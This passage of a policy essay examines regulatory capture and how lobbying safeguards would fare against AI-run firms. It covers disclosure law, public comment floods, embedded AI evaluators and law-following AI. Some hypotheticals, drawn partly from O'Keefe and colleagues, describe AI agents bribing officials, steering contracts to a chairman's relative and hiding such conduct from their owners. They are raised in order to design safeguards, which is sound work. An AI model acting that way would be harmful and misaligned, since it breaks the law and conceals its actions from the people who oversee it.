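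The available experiments tested members of the public, not officials. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes closest to testing cultural capture. In it, a chatbot worked arguments about a universal basic income into people's conversations without telling them. This had little effect, whereas a single open conversation with an AI moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 64th percentile. Eight weeks is short compared with a career at an agency, but the result doesn't support the idea that people absorb an AI's outlook just by using it.

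People may also discount an AI that they think has an agenda. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found this for political bias, and an official might react similarly to an AI that spoke for a bank. We also don't know how an AI would compare with a trusted lobbyist. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with human advocates, but the humans appeared only in 30-to-60-second videos and had no long-standing relationship with the viewers.

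### Hiring the people it lacks

An AI-run firm could hire people who already have relationships with politicians instead of building its own. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues describe American lobbying as a market in which companies gain indirect links to politicians by hiring the politicians' former employees. Large technology companies already use this market heavily. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) reports that 73% of Meta's 89 in-house lobbying staff had worked on Capitol Hill. Any company that can sign a contract and pay the fee could hire people with the same background.

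The fee would limit how many small provisions were worth pursuing. In the earlier battery example, a $30,000 attempt with a 10% chance of success made sense for any provision worth more than $300,000. If the company also had to pay a well-connected lobbyist $60,000, the total would be $90,000, and the provision would have to be worth more than $900,000. Lobbyists might also raise their prices, because cheap analysis would bring them more clients while the number of senators stayed the same.

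An AI-run firm could supply money more easily than contacts, although the law restricts some ways of giving it. As cainhillier explains, an ordinary political action committee (PAC) raises money from individuals, who may each give up to $5,000 a year, and it can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A firm with no human managers or shareholders would have few people to ask. Super PACs have no such limits, but they must disclose their donors. A firm could also give to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors and can pass money on to a super PAC. The public might then never learn that an AI-run firm had paid for a campaign.

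An AI-run firm could also offer jobs to regulators. A regulator who hopes for a well-paid post in the industry has a reason to be lenient before anyone makes an offer, and may not care that the boss would be an AI. Cooling-off rules, which make officials wait before they lobby their former colleagues, would also apply to officials the firm hired.

An industry with few human employees would probably be worse at cultural capture. Fewer people would move between the agency and the companies, and regulators of a bank without bankers would have nobody there to identify with. Companies could partly make up for this by hiring former agency staff as lobbyists, who would meet officials as former colleagues even if an AI had written everything they said.

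### What a hired lobbyist can refuse or reveal

A human lobbyist gives a firm access but can also turn down a job, tell a reporter about it or testify about it later. Prosecutors can charge a lobbyist who breaks the law, but as LoPucki observed, the police cannot arrest software. Federal disclosure reports list the individual lobbyists who worked for each client, so investigators know whom to question.

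Lobbyists have a selfish reason to refuse some work. Suppose a client offers $20,000 for a campaign that involves misleading a senator's office. If the office found out and stopped taking the lobbyist's calls, the median lobbyist who is a former aide might lose $182,000 a year in revenue. Counting only one year's loss, the job isn't worth taking if the chance of that is above 11%. This protects officials from lies they are likely to discover, but does little about one-sided arguments that are true, or amendments whose purpose nobody asks about.

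Intermediaries can also check corporate influence by exposing it, though they don't do so often or quickly. A former employee told Reuters about Amazon's shift from defeating privacy bills to drafting them, which outsiders could hardly have worked out from the text of the bills. But Reuters published its article after Virginia had passed its privacy law, and many people must have known about the drafting without telling a reporter.

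An AI-run firm could weaken the check by telling its lobbyists very little. A contractor who receives a one-page brief and a list of meetings knows much less than Amazon's policy staff, who knew what the company wanted and why. If the firm divided 40 related amendments among 40 lobbyists, each might believe their own amendment was minor, and none could reveal the plan.

AI systems may refuse less often than a cautious person would. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the chatbots argued the assigned side in every conversation. The positions were ordinary ones, for immigration or against a minimum wage, so this doesn't show that the chatbots would deceive an official if asked. But it does mean that AI refusals to take sides wouldn't force a firm to use a human advocate.

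### Which of these channels need people by nature?

Cultural capture, at least as Kwak described it, is the channel most likely to inherently need people. It grows out of shared careers and friendships, which a firm can't create, though it can hire someone who has them. The influence that comes from status probably doesn't need people, because people already defer to models and machines.

The need for personal contacts looks more like a custom. Boehner relied on people he knew because he had no other way to tell who was honest. An AI with a long public record of accurate claims might eventually earn similar trust, unless its owner could discard a bad reputation by starting a new company. For now, a firm that wants a senator to listen would do better to hire the senator's former aide.

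Donations need people only where the law requires them. If a company is allowed to fund a super PAC, it makes no practical difference whether a person or an AI decides to send the money. Job offers need an official who wants the job, but the firm needs only a salary to offer and the legal power to employ someone.

Officials could also make human contacts less valuable by delegating more of their work to AI. If an agency used AI to sort meeting requests and summarise the arguments, an AI-run firm with a well-written submission would be better able to compete at that stage with a lobbyist who had spent years getting to know the staff.

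## Which procedures have limited capture by human-run firms?

Governments have many procedures for limiting industry influence, but researchers have rarely measured whether those procedures change what officials decide. The best evidence supports giving consumers a paid representative. Researchers have studied notice and comment far more, and much of that research finds that business gains the most from commenting.

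### Public money for the other side

Most US states have an office that represents consumers when a utility asks to raise its rates. The office's lawyers and economists can examine the utility's figures and challenge them before the regulator. This avoids the problem Olson described, because a small compulsory charge on every customer can pay for work that no single customer has a reason to fund.

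Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector*, found that regulators' decisions were more favourable to consumers in states with a consumer advocate. It is one of the few studies of safeguards that measure what regulators decided. The study was observational, and states whose politicians already sided with consumers may have been more likely to create an advocate's office. Lower bills also aren't always in the public interest, for example if the utility then neglects its power lines.

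In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) made the more ambitious proposal of bringing a public interest group into the relationship between regulator and firm. A regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years can save a lot of trouble by cooperating, but that closeness also makes capture easier. The group would therefore see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

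Suppose a lenient deal is worth $10 million to a firm and winning over the regulator costs $6 million, leaving the firm $4 million ahead. If it also has to spend $6 million winning over the group, it loses $2 million. Ayres and Braithwaite saw that the group might be won over too, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. A group with that much power could also block deals that would benefit everyone. Many US environmental laws already let citizens sue polluters, but the full proposal is largely untested.

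### Experts who work for the legislature

A legislature can also hire people who know enough to question a lobbyist. The research on model bills suggests that state legislatures with more staff probably pass fewer copied bills. For technical subjects, the best-known American example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress set up in 1972. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. The office consulted companies and other outsiders, but its own staff were responsible for its reports. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

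It is hard to tell whether the office limited capture. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995, and control of Congress had just changed hands, so comparing the years before and after wouldn't isolate the office's effect. Zeng and colleagues want states to expand their nonpartisan drafting offices and create technology fellowships that industry doesn't fund. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in both government and civil society. These proposals are sensible, but most of the evidence for them comes from studies of ordinary legislative staff.

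### Does notice and comment restrain business?

In principle, notice and comment gives a tenant the same right to be heard as a bank, and the agency must respond to significant comments from either, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains.

Rossi and Stack (2023) write that regulated firms and other business interests often dominate the substantive comments on proposed rules, and that many rules attract no comments from individuals or groups representing the public. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, found that individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests tended to send enormous comments that seemed meant for "packing the record" in case of a lawsuit. They studied more than 52,000 comments on five climate and energy rules, according to the Center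 for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) tested whether this imbalance affects the rules themselves, using more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and that other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little evidence of a business advantage.

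Later work on the Dodd-Frank Act suggests the same. Carpenter and his co-authors studied more than 800 actions by seven agencies and linked changes in the rules to the commenters' wealth, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. None of this proves capture, because companies may win changes by pointing out real mistakes. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar also reported, in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, that agencies were especially responsive to coalitions of different kinds of organisations.

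Comments can also supply the wording of a rule. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of how AI could help people comment on US rules, used a language model to sort 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision in both the proposed and the final rule. The model classified 13.8% of them as cases where the agency had adopted specific phrasing from the comment. A human checker confirmed 80% of those classifications, which would lower the share to about 11%. The share was 26% for provisions the agency had added after the proposal and 10.8% for those it had modified. This is a kind of industry authorship when the commenter is a company, but the percentages include every kind of commenter and apply only to comments that matched a provision.

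### Hearing without heeding

An agency's reply to a comment doesn't show that the comment had any effect. Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

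Agencies can evidently turn down powerful commenters, which is partly reassuring for anyone worried about capture. Citation counts, which some researchers use to measure influence, may be a poor measure of it. *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy less often. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response.

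Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, examined individual obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, in rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But some rules attract both more comments and more revisions, and within a single rule the difference was smaller and could easily have arisen by chance. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, in who has the resources to find the obligations that matter and contest them. Their sample favours rules that drew much attention, so a little-noticed rule might work differently.

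### Who supplies the evidence on AI?

Tran and colleagues examined the question for AI. They collected comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing short and duplicate comments, they counted the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664. Under Wagner's theory of information capture, one might expect companies to cite the most sources.

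They supplied less than most other groups. The model, leaving out differences between dockets and organisations, was

expected citations = *k* × *r* × (number of words)^1.26.

Here *k* is a constant and *r* depends on the commenter. The value of *r* is 1 for a business, 1.67 for a trade association, 2.15 for a government body, 2.32 for a civil society organisation and 2.40 for a university. Only individuals, at 0.62, cited less than businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

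Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their result counts against a simple version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm regulators with citations. It is less relevant to Wagner's version, which concerns the total volume and complexity of what a party submits, because the comparison holds length constant and length is a large part of volume. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by 2^1.26, or about 2.4. A business comment would therefore contain about as many citations as a university comment half as long, and agency staff would have twice as much to read.

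The researchers also left out every attachment after the first, because those were mostly duplicates or supporting material such as research papers. That makes sense in a study of what commenters cite, but it can exclude the long technical appendices that worried Wagner. Companies can make claims about their own unpublished systems without citing anything, and those claims may be the hardest for an agency to check. Many of the 40 dockets were requests for information that haven't led to a rule, so companies had less reason to prepare for a lawsuit. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the citations affected any decision.

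Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, civil society groups and universities, made 55% of all the citations to a commenter's own work. If a few organisations repeatedly submit evidence they produced themselves, regulators may see a narrower range of evidence than the number of comments suggests.

### What courts add

Courts enforce agencies' duty to respond to comments, and they can sometimes stop corrosive capture. In 1981 the US government dropped a rule that would have required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which the industry had fought for years. The insurer State Farm sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered simply requiring airbags, and the agency had to reconsider its decision.

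The case also illustrates unequal access to the courts. Drivers had the most to gain from airbags, but they had on their side a large insurance company that stood to gain financially from fewer injuries. A regulated firm can nearly always challenge a rule that applies to it, while a member of the public first has to show a concrete injury. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* argues what its title states and adds that the process causes long delays. Delay helps whichever side prefers the existing rules. That is often the industry when an agency wants to impose a new duty, but it was the public when the government wanted to drop the airbag rule.

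Notice and comment protects the public only if agencies use it. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) found that six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration and skipped public comment for 182 of them. President Trump also told agencies they need not seek comment when repealing rules they believe conflict with ten Supreme Court decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*. Even if the procedure favours business, skipping it leaves people who benefit from a safety rule with no formal chance to object before it is repealed, while companies can still make their case in private.

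### Private meetings

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski point out that agencies make many of their most important decisions before they publish a proposal, which is also when they most need outside information. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2014) explains that lobbyists may seek off-the-record conversations at this stage either to influence the content of the proposal or to keep the subject off the agency's agenda. If they keep it off the agenda, nobody else will have a proposal to comment on.

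Governments can ban or limit officials' contacts with outsiders, or make officials record them. The White House office that reviews major federal rules keeps a public log of its meetings with outsiders. Industry representatives made up 65% of the participants and public interest groups 12%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29% more likely to change.

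Lobbyists may ask for meetings about rules that are already likely to change. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) analysed more than 1,500 rules with a statistical model meant to account for this selection. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. So the log has let researchers measure a business advantage, but there is no sign that it has removed one. Open access to meetings also favours organisations that can afford to keep someone in Washington.

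### Saying who wrote the text

Lobbying disclosures usually show who paid a lobbyist and roughly what for, but not what the lobbyist wrote. The details vary a lot. In Maine, Zeng and colleagues could see which bills a company had lobbied on and how much it had spent each month, but Utah's disclosures did not include spending.

A "legislative footprint" is a published record of who supplied or influenced a bill's text. Zeng and colleagues want committee reports to identify model language and the source of any outside edits. Since 2024, German ministries have had to use a bill's explanatory notes to describe any substantial contribution lobbyists made to its content.

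The evidence that such a record would change votes comes mainly from leaks and press reports. News of Citigroup's drafting changed Daniel Kildee's vote but didn't stop the swaps bill. Publicity did lead Congress to drop the tax-software companies' provision. Both cases suggest disclosure works best when it comes early and legislators can remove the provision without losing something they need.

Legislatures can easily cut back voluntary disclosure, as California's did when it named fewer sponsors after critical press coverage. A legal duty to disclose would be harder to abandon, but a company could still pass its draft to a trade association and have the association named instead.

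### Cooling-off periods

Former US senators must wait two years before they lobby Congress, and former House members must wait one. The wait is meant to make their contacts less valuable and give officials less reason to please a future employer. It probably delays lobbying through those contacts more than it prevents it, since former colleagues may still be in office when the wait ends. Former members can also advise a company in the meantime without contacting anyone in Congress.

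*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving door laws were less likely to go on to work in the private sector, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. A commission with less expertise may depend more on what the utility tells it, so these laws could make information capture worse.

The hope of a private job does not always make officials lenient. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) note that research on former insiders who lobby agencies is still limited. There is evidence that cooling-off laws change officials' careers,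 but not yet that they affect regulatory decisions.

### Examiners inside the bank

US regulators station examiners full time in the largest banks. An examiner who sees the books every day should be able to spot trouble that the bank would leave out of a report. But examiners depend on the bank's staff for information, and it is awkward for them to keep challenging people they work beside.

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and hesitated to speak up. One employee said they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job. This is the influence through relationships that Kwak described, which can occur without a job offer.

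Having many examiners is not enough to prevent capture. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that one regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank when its traders lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives. The bank had withheld important information from the examiners, but they had also failed to follow up on warning signs in the reports they received.

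Close supervision can still be useful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks of similar size, some of which got more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study measures attention rather than where examiners work, so it supports supervision in general more than stationing examiners inside banks.

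### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators and named embedded bank supervisors as a precedent. The following month the company announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company.

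Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, reports the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

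METR's assessment of research at Anthropic that November had a broader restriction, which let the company redact any non-public information. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR took no payment, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the work over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

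OpenAI kept more control when METR evaluated one of its models in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. A company with that power can withhold an evaluator's conclusions as well as the evidence for them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has a small staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. A bank can't turn its examiners away, and they can order it to change. The comparison with banking therefore makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is, and social ties are what went wrong in New York.

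The evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are confidential by law. METR can disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a sign of independence, but it is not yet evidence that embedded evaluators can stop a company from doing something it wants to do.

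### Ranking the safeguards

The safeguards with the best evidence give the government, or those representing the public, their own paid experts. Safeguards that only let everyone take part tend to favour those who can afford to. The safeguards are ordered here by the strength of the evidence that they limit industry influence, not by how well they might work.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it limits industry influence | How it can favour large firms |
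|---|---|---|
| 1. Public consumer advocates | Decisions favour consumers more in states that have them | Firms can lobby to cut the budget |
| 2. In-house legislative staff | Less copying where there is more staff, but no good test of technical offices | Firms can hire experienced staff away |
| 3. Bank supervision | Safer lending under closer supervision, but serious failures by resident examiners | Examiners depend on the bank for information |
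| 4. Judicial review | Clear successes in individual cases | Lawsuits are expensive, and firms can more easily bring them |
| 5. Publishing who wrote a text | A few changed votes and one provision removed | A trade association can stand in for the firm |
| 6. Notice and comment | Agencies reject many comments, but business usually has more influence than others | It rewards legal and technical work |
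| 7. Cooling-off periods | Fewer officials move to industry, with no clear effect on decisions | Firms can pay for advice during the wait |
| 8. Logs of private meetings | They reveal influence, with no sign that they reduce it | Firms can attend more meetings |
| 9. Embedded AI evaluators | One public disagreement so far | The company sets the terms of access |
| 10. Tripartism | Largely untested | Firms may win over the group |

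## Would those procedures work against firms run by AI?

Firms run by AI would weaken some of these safeguards much more than others. Lobbying disclosure, cooling-off periods and bribery law all regulate what people do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) observes that the law regulates companies by regulating the people who act for them, and an AI-run firm would have few or no such people. Notice and comment works partly because a serious comment takes effort to write. Text comparison depends only on a bill's wording, so it works the same way whoever wrote the bill.

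### Would software have to register as a lobbyist?

The main federal law on the subject, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, makes companies and lobbying firms register with Congress and report on their lobbying every quarter. The definition of a lobbyist in the U.S. Code has four parts, and they fit a person much better than a computer program:

| A lobbyist is | Would software qualify? |
|---|---|
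| An "individual" | Probably not. The Act lists individuals separately from companies and other organisations and has no category for software |
| Employed or retained for pay | Probably not. A company pays the supplier, not the software |
| Someone who makes more than one lobbying contact | Yes, after two emails |
| Someone who spends at least 20% of their time for the client on lobbying, over three months | Unclear, because software has no working hours |

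If software sent every message, a company would probably not have to register its own lobbying, however much it spent. Registration is required only if at least one employee is a lobbyist, and the Act defines both employees and lobbyists as individuals. This is an inference from the wording, and a court could disagree. Patent law offers some support for it, because the patent statute also uses the word "individual". A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a natural person can be an inventor, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on AI.

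The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes the Act's policy as disclosing the "real parties in interest", so a prosecutor could argue that an AI system's emails are really contacts by the employee who set it up. But that employee would still have to spend a fifth of their time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist.

The guidance gives an example of two lawyers who work for the same client. The first contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying. The second spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so their firm doesn't have to register for that client, whatever the client pays. The firm still wouldn't have to register if software replaced either lawyer.

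AI can also take a human lobbyist below the threshold, and this could happen today at a company run by people. Suppose a company's only government affairs manager works 40 hours a week and spends two of them meeting officials and ten preparing. Lobbying takes up 30% of her time, so she is a lobbyist. If AI does most of the preparation and she needs only four hours to check it, the share falls to 15% and she no longer meets the definition, although she sees the same officials just as often.

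The Act would work better if an AI-run firm hired outside lobbyists, as it probably would to get a senator's attention. The lobbying firm would have to register and name the AI-run firm as its client. But it would have to disclose little more about an American client than the client's name, address and line of business, so readers might not learn that no person runs the company. Companies that never register may also escape notice, because the law doesn't require GAO to look for them in its annual audits of lobbying reports.

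Rules elsewhere also count human hours. Since January 2026, organisations in Canada have had to register when their employees together spend eight hours on federal lobbying in four weeks, according to Shore, in *Surge in federal lobbying registrations projected*. Alaska's definition may be broader. It covers people paid to communicate with officials "directly or through the person's agents" for more than ten hours in 30 days, according to the Minnesota Campaign Finance Board's *Definition of lobbying by state*. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under common law, the law made through judges' decisions, so Alaska's definition may not cover someone who lobbies through AI agents. An AI system could also write to the whole legislature in far less than ten hours.

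A bill in Congress, H.R. 7231, would close part of the federal gap. It would lower the 20% threshold to 10% and treat paid advisers who direct or substantially influence lobbying contacts as lobbyists, according to Congress.wiki's *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act*. The manager in the example would again count as a lobbyist, and a person paid to direct the software might too, but software that nobody directed probably would not.

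A spending threshold would also miss a lot of lobbying. A company that does its own lobbying is exempt from registering if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on it. If AI can write a letter for a dollar, a company could send a different one to each of the 535 members of Congress for $535. Registration would be more reliable if it depended on the number of contacts made for a company, by people or by software.

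### Former officials and bribes

A cooling-off period can't apply to software, which has never held office, and it doesn't stop former officials from advising a company. A former Senate aide could spend a week telling an AI system which arguments persuade each member of a committee. The system could then use that advice in every letter it wrote, without the aide contacting anyone in Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) explains that strategic advice from former lawmakers is also largely exempt from federal lobbying reports. Human lobbyists can use the same advice, but an AI system could apply it to many more letters at once.

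Bribery law works better against firms run by AI, because the official who takes the bribe is still a person. An official who knowingly sells a vote commits a crime no matter who pays. Convicting the payer is harder, because federal law requires proof that the payer acted corruptly and intended to influence an official act.

If an owner tells a company's AI to get an amendment passed, the AI might offer a contract to a business that belongs to the committee chairman's brother. The owner wouldn't have intended a bribe, and people disagree about whether an AI can intend anything. Prosecutors might still be able to charge an owner who had deliberately avoided finding out what the AI was doing.

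O'Keefe and colleagues warn that some AI agents might be willing to bribe legislators and would be hard to catch. An AI has no selfish reason to testify against its owner in return for a lighter sentence, someone might be able to erase its memory, and it could hide the crime from its owner. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law has workable ways to deal with intent, and in their examples they ask whether a court would infer intent if a person had done the same things. If companies had to keep their AI systems' instructions and messages, prosecutors might have better evidence than a private conversation between two people provides.

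### When a comment costs almost nothing to write

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California, voted down proposed fees on gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. It had received at least 20,000 emails that a public affairs consultant had generated with CiviClick, an AI-powered platform. The board normally gets a handful of comments on an item, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency.

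Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but that is only their judgement. The sample was also too small to show how many emails were forged, and some residents may have agreed to let the platform write for them.

A rulemaking isn't a vote, so an agency can group comments that make the same point and answer them once. Twenty thousand versions of one argument are easier to handle than 2,000 different technical objections, any of which might be significant enough that a court would expect a reply. Lobbying reports won't reveal who is behind either set of comments, because federal lobbying law doesn't treat comments in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts. Hawaii's rules are broader. The Hawaii State Ethics Commission's *Lobbyist Registration & Expenditure Reporting* (2026) explains that lobbying there includes asking people to contact officials about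 a bill or rule.

In September 2026, California's governor signed a law responding to such floods. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" for the purposes of state laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help them take part, as long as they don't send much more than an ordinary person would.

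The law is unclear about AI-run firms. California's public records law still counts a limited liability company as a person, so a company with no people in it might be able to demand records even though the software running it could not. A court might refuse, because the legislature wrote that it meant entities "capable of genuine participation in democratic governance". The permission to use AI also mentions only natural persons, so it is unclear how far any company may use AI to write comments.

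The Assembly committee wasn't sure what effect the bill would have, since no agency had been treating AI as a person. Opponents asked how officials would identify AI without interrogating the people who wrote to them. The law lets agencies use verification tools that AI developers must provide. The committee describes these tools as checking audio, images and video, but most comments are text.

The first version of the bill also covered the Political Reform Act, which regulates lobbyists in California, but the final law does not. That may be for the best, because declaring that software isn't a person could have helped a company argue that its software isn't a lobbyist.

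Another California bill shows the same difficulty. The state already bans lobbyists from sending officials messages in the names of invented people, or of real people without their consent. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1736* (2026) reports that a committee voted 13–0 in April to extend the ban to companies that employ lobbyists or hire lobbying firms. A company that lobbied only through software would do neither, so the extended ban wouldn't cover it. The new ban on faking human participation with AI would, but only if the company acted "knowingly", which raises the same problem as intent does in bribery law.

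### Checking what a provision does

If companies use AI to reword copied bills, a legislature can compare what the provisions do instead of how they are worded. In the earlier example of the home battery tax credit, an AI system could work out that changing "manufactured" to "assembled" would let importers of battery cells qualify, and estimate the cost to the state. It could check every other amendment the same way before a vote. The effect of a provision is harder to disguise than the source of its wording, because a company that changes the effect may lose what it wanted.

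Legislatures could also keep better records of a bill's origin, since software can save each version of a text with the name of whoever supplied the change. The records should include text that legislators ask for. Michael Bopp, the lawyer whose wording went into a House bill on derivatives, said congressional aides had asked him for it. Under the federal Act, a written reply to an official's request for "specific information" is not a lobbying contact. Lawyers could argue about whether a draft counts, and a legislature could avoid the argument by recording all outside text. A company could still keep its influence out of the record by explaining what it wanted by phone and letting the legislator's own AI write the words.

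Citizen groups are getting similar tools. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people search AI laws and policies from many governments, ask questions about a bill and draft changes to it. On 360 questions for which it first had to find the right documents, the system retrieved an average of 83.0% of the relevant passages, compared with 99.1% on a test that supplied the documents. Missing about one passage in six is a serious weakness for a group trying to find a single damaging amendment.

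Gaikwad and colleagues also watched 24 people use the system to read two AI bills that were new to them. When asked what they would change, participants mostly wanted to know how the bills would apply in practice, such as what they covered and who would enforce them. Those questions would expose a phrase like Workday's "controlling factor". The system cited a passage for each claim, but participants rarely opened these passages, so they might not have noticed if an answer had left out an exemption.

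Public consumer advocates and legislative staff should get more from such tools than volunteers would, because checking the answers is part of their job. Examiners stationed in an AI-run firm would have no staff to befriend, and such friendships were part of the trouble at the New York banks. But they would also have nobody to question, so they would depend on the company's records and the AI's account of its decisions.

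### Who supplies the government's AI?

Most legislatures can't build their own models, so they may have to check a company's amendments with tools from that company or one with similar interests. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for a dollar. The next month, the House of Representatives announced that it would give staff access to Microsoft's Copilot. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department also regulates driverless cars, including those of Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google. California's verification tools create a similar dependence, because agencies will rely on AI developers to identify what their own systems produced.

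None of this shows that a supplier has biased a draft in its own favour, but a tool could affect the law even if nobody biased it deliberately. If staff ask it for a clause on AI developers' liability, its first suggestion may become the starting point for later drafts, as Virginia's privacy law did in other states. A supplier could also raise its price once an office had stopped hiring people who could draft without the tool.

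An office could look for bias by asking models from several companies to draft the same clause. It could include an open-weight model running on the office's own computers and have a lawyer compare the drafts. The test would miss any bias all the models shared, but it would make the office less dependent on one supplier.

### What if the AI always obeyed the law?

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They contrast these "law-following AIs" with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves their employers' interests. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights. Anyone wanting to use an agent in a high-stakes setting might first have to show that it was law-following.

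The proposal doesn't require perfect obedience to every law, and it gives priority to the most important ones, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure whether the requirement should extend beyond high-stakes settings, so it might not cover a company's lobbying.

A law-following AI lobbyist would refuse to bribe a committee chairman or forge residents' emails. It could still do most of what Citigroup, Amazon and Workday did, because writing a bill for a legislator is legal. If a rule required batteries to switch off at 60 degrees, the AI would never help its company sell one that ran hotter. But it could help persuade the agency to raise the limit to 80, and then help sell batteries that ran up to the new limit.

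AI that strictly obeyed the law could even make lobbying more valuable to the company using it. Suppose a rule costs $1 million a year to follow, while a company that secretly broke it would expect to pay $200,000 a year in fines. Repeal would save a company whose AI always complied five times as much as it would save the lawbreaker, so the compliant company would have more to gain from lobbying against the rule. This doesn't justify lawbreaking, because the public can contest a proposed repeal much more easily than a hidden violation.

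O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is an attractive standard for AI because democratic governments enact it. This argument is weaker when a company helped write the law its AI obeys.

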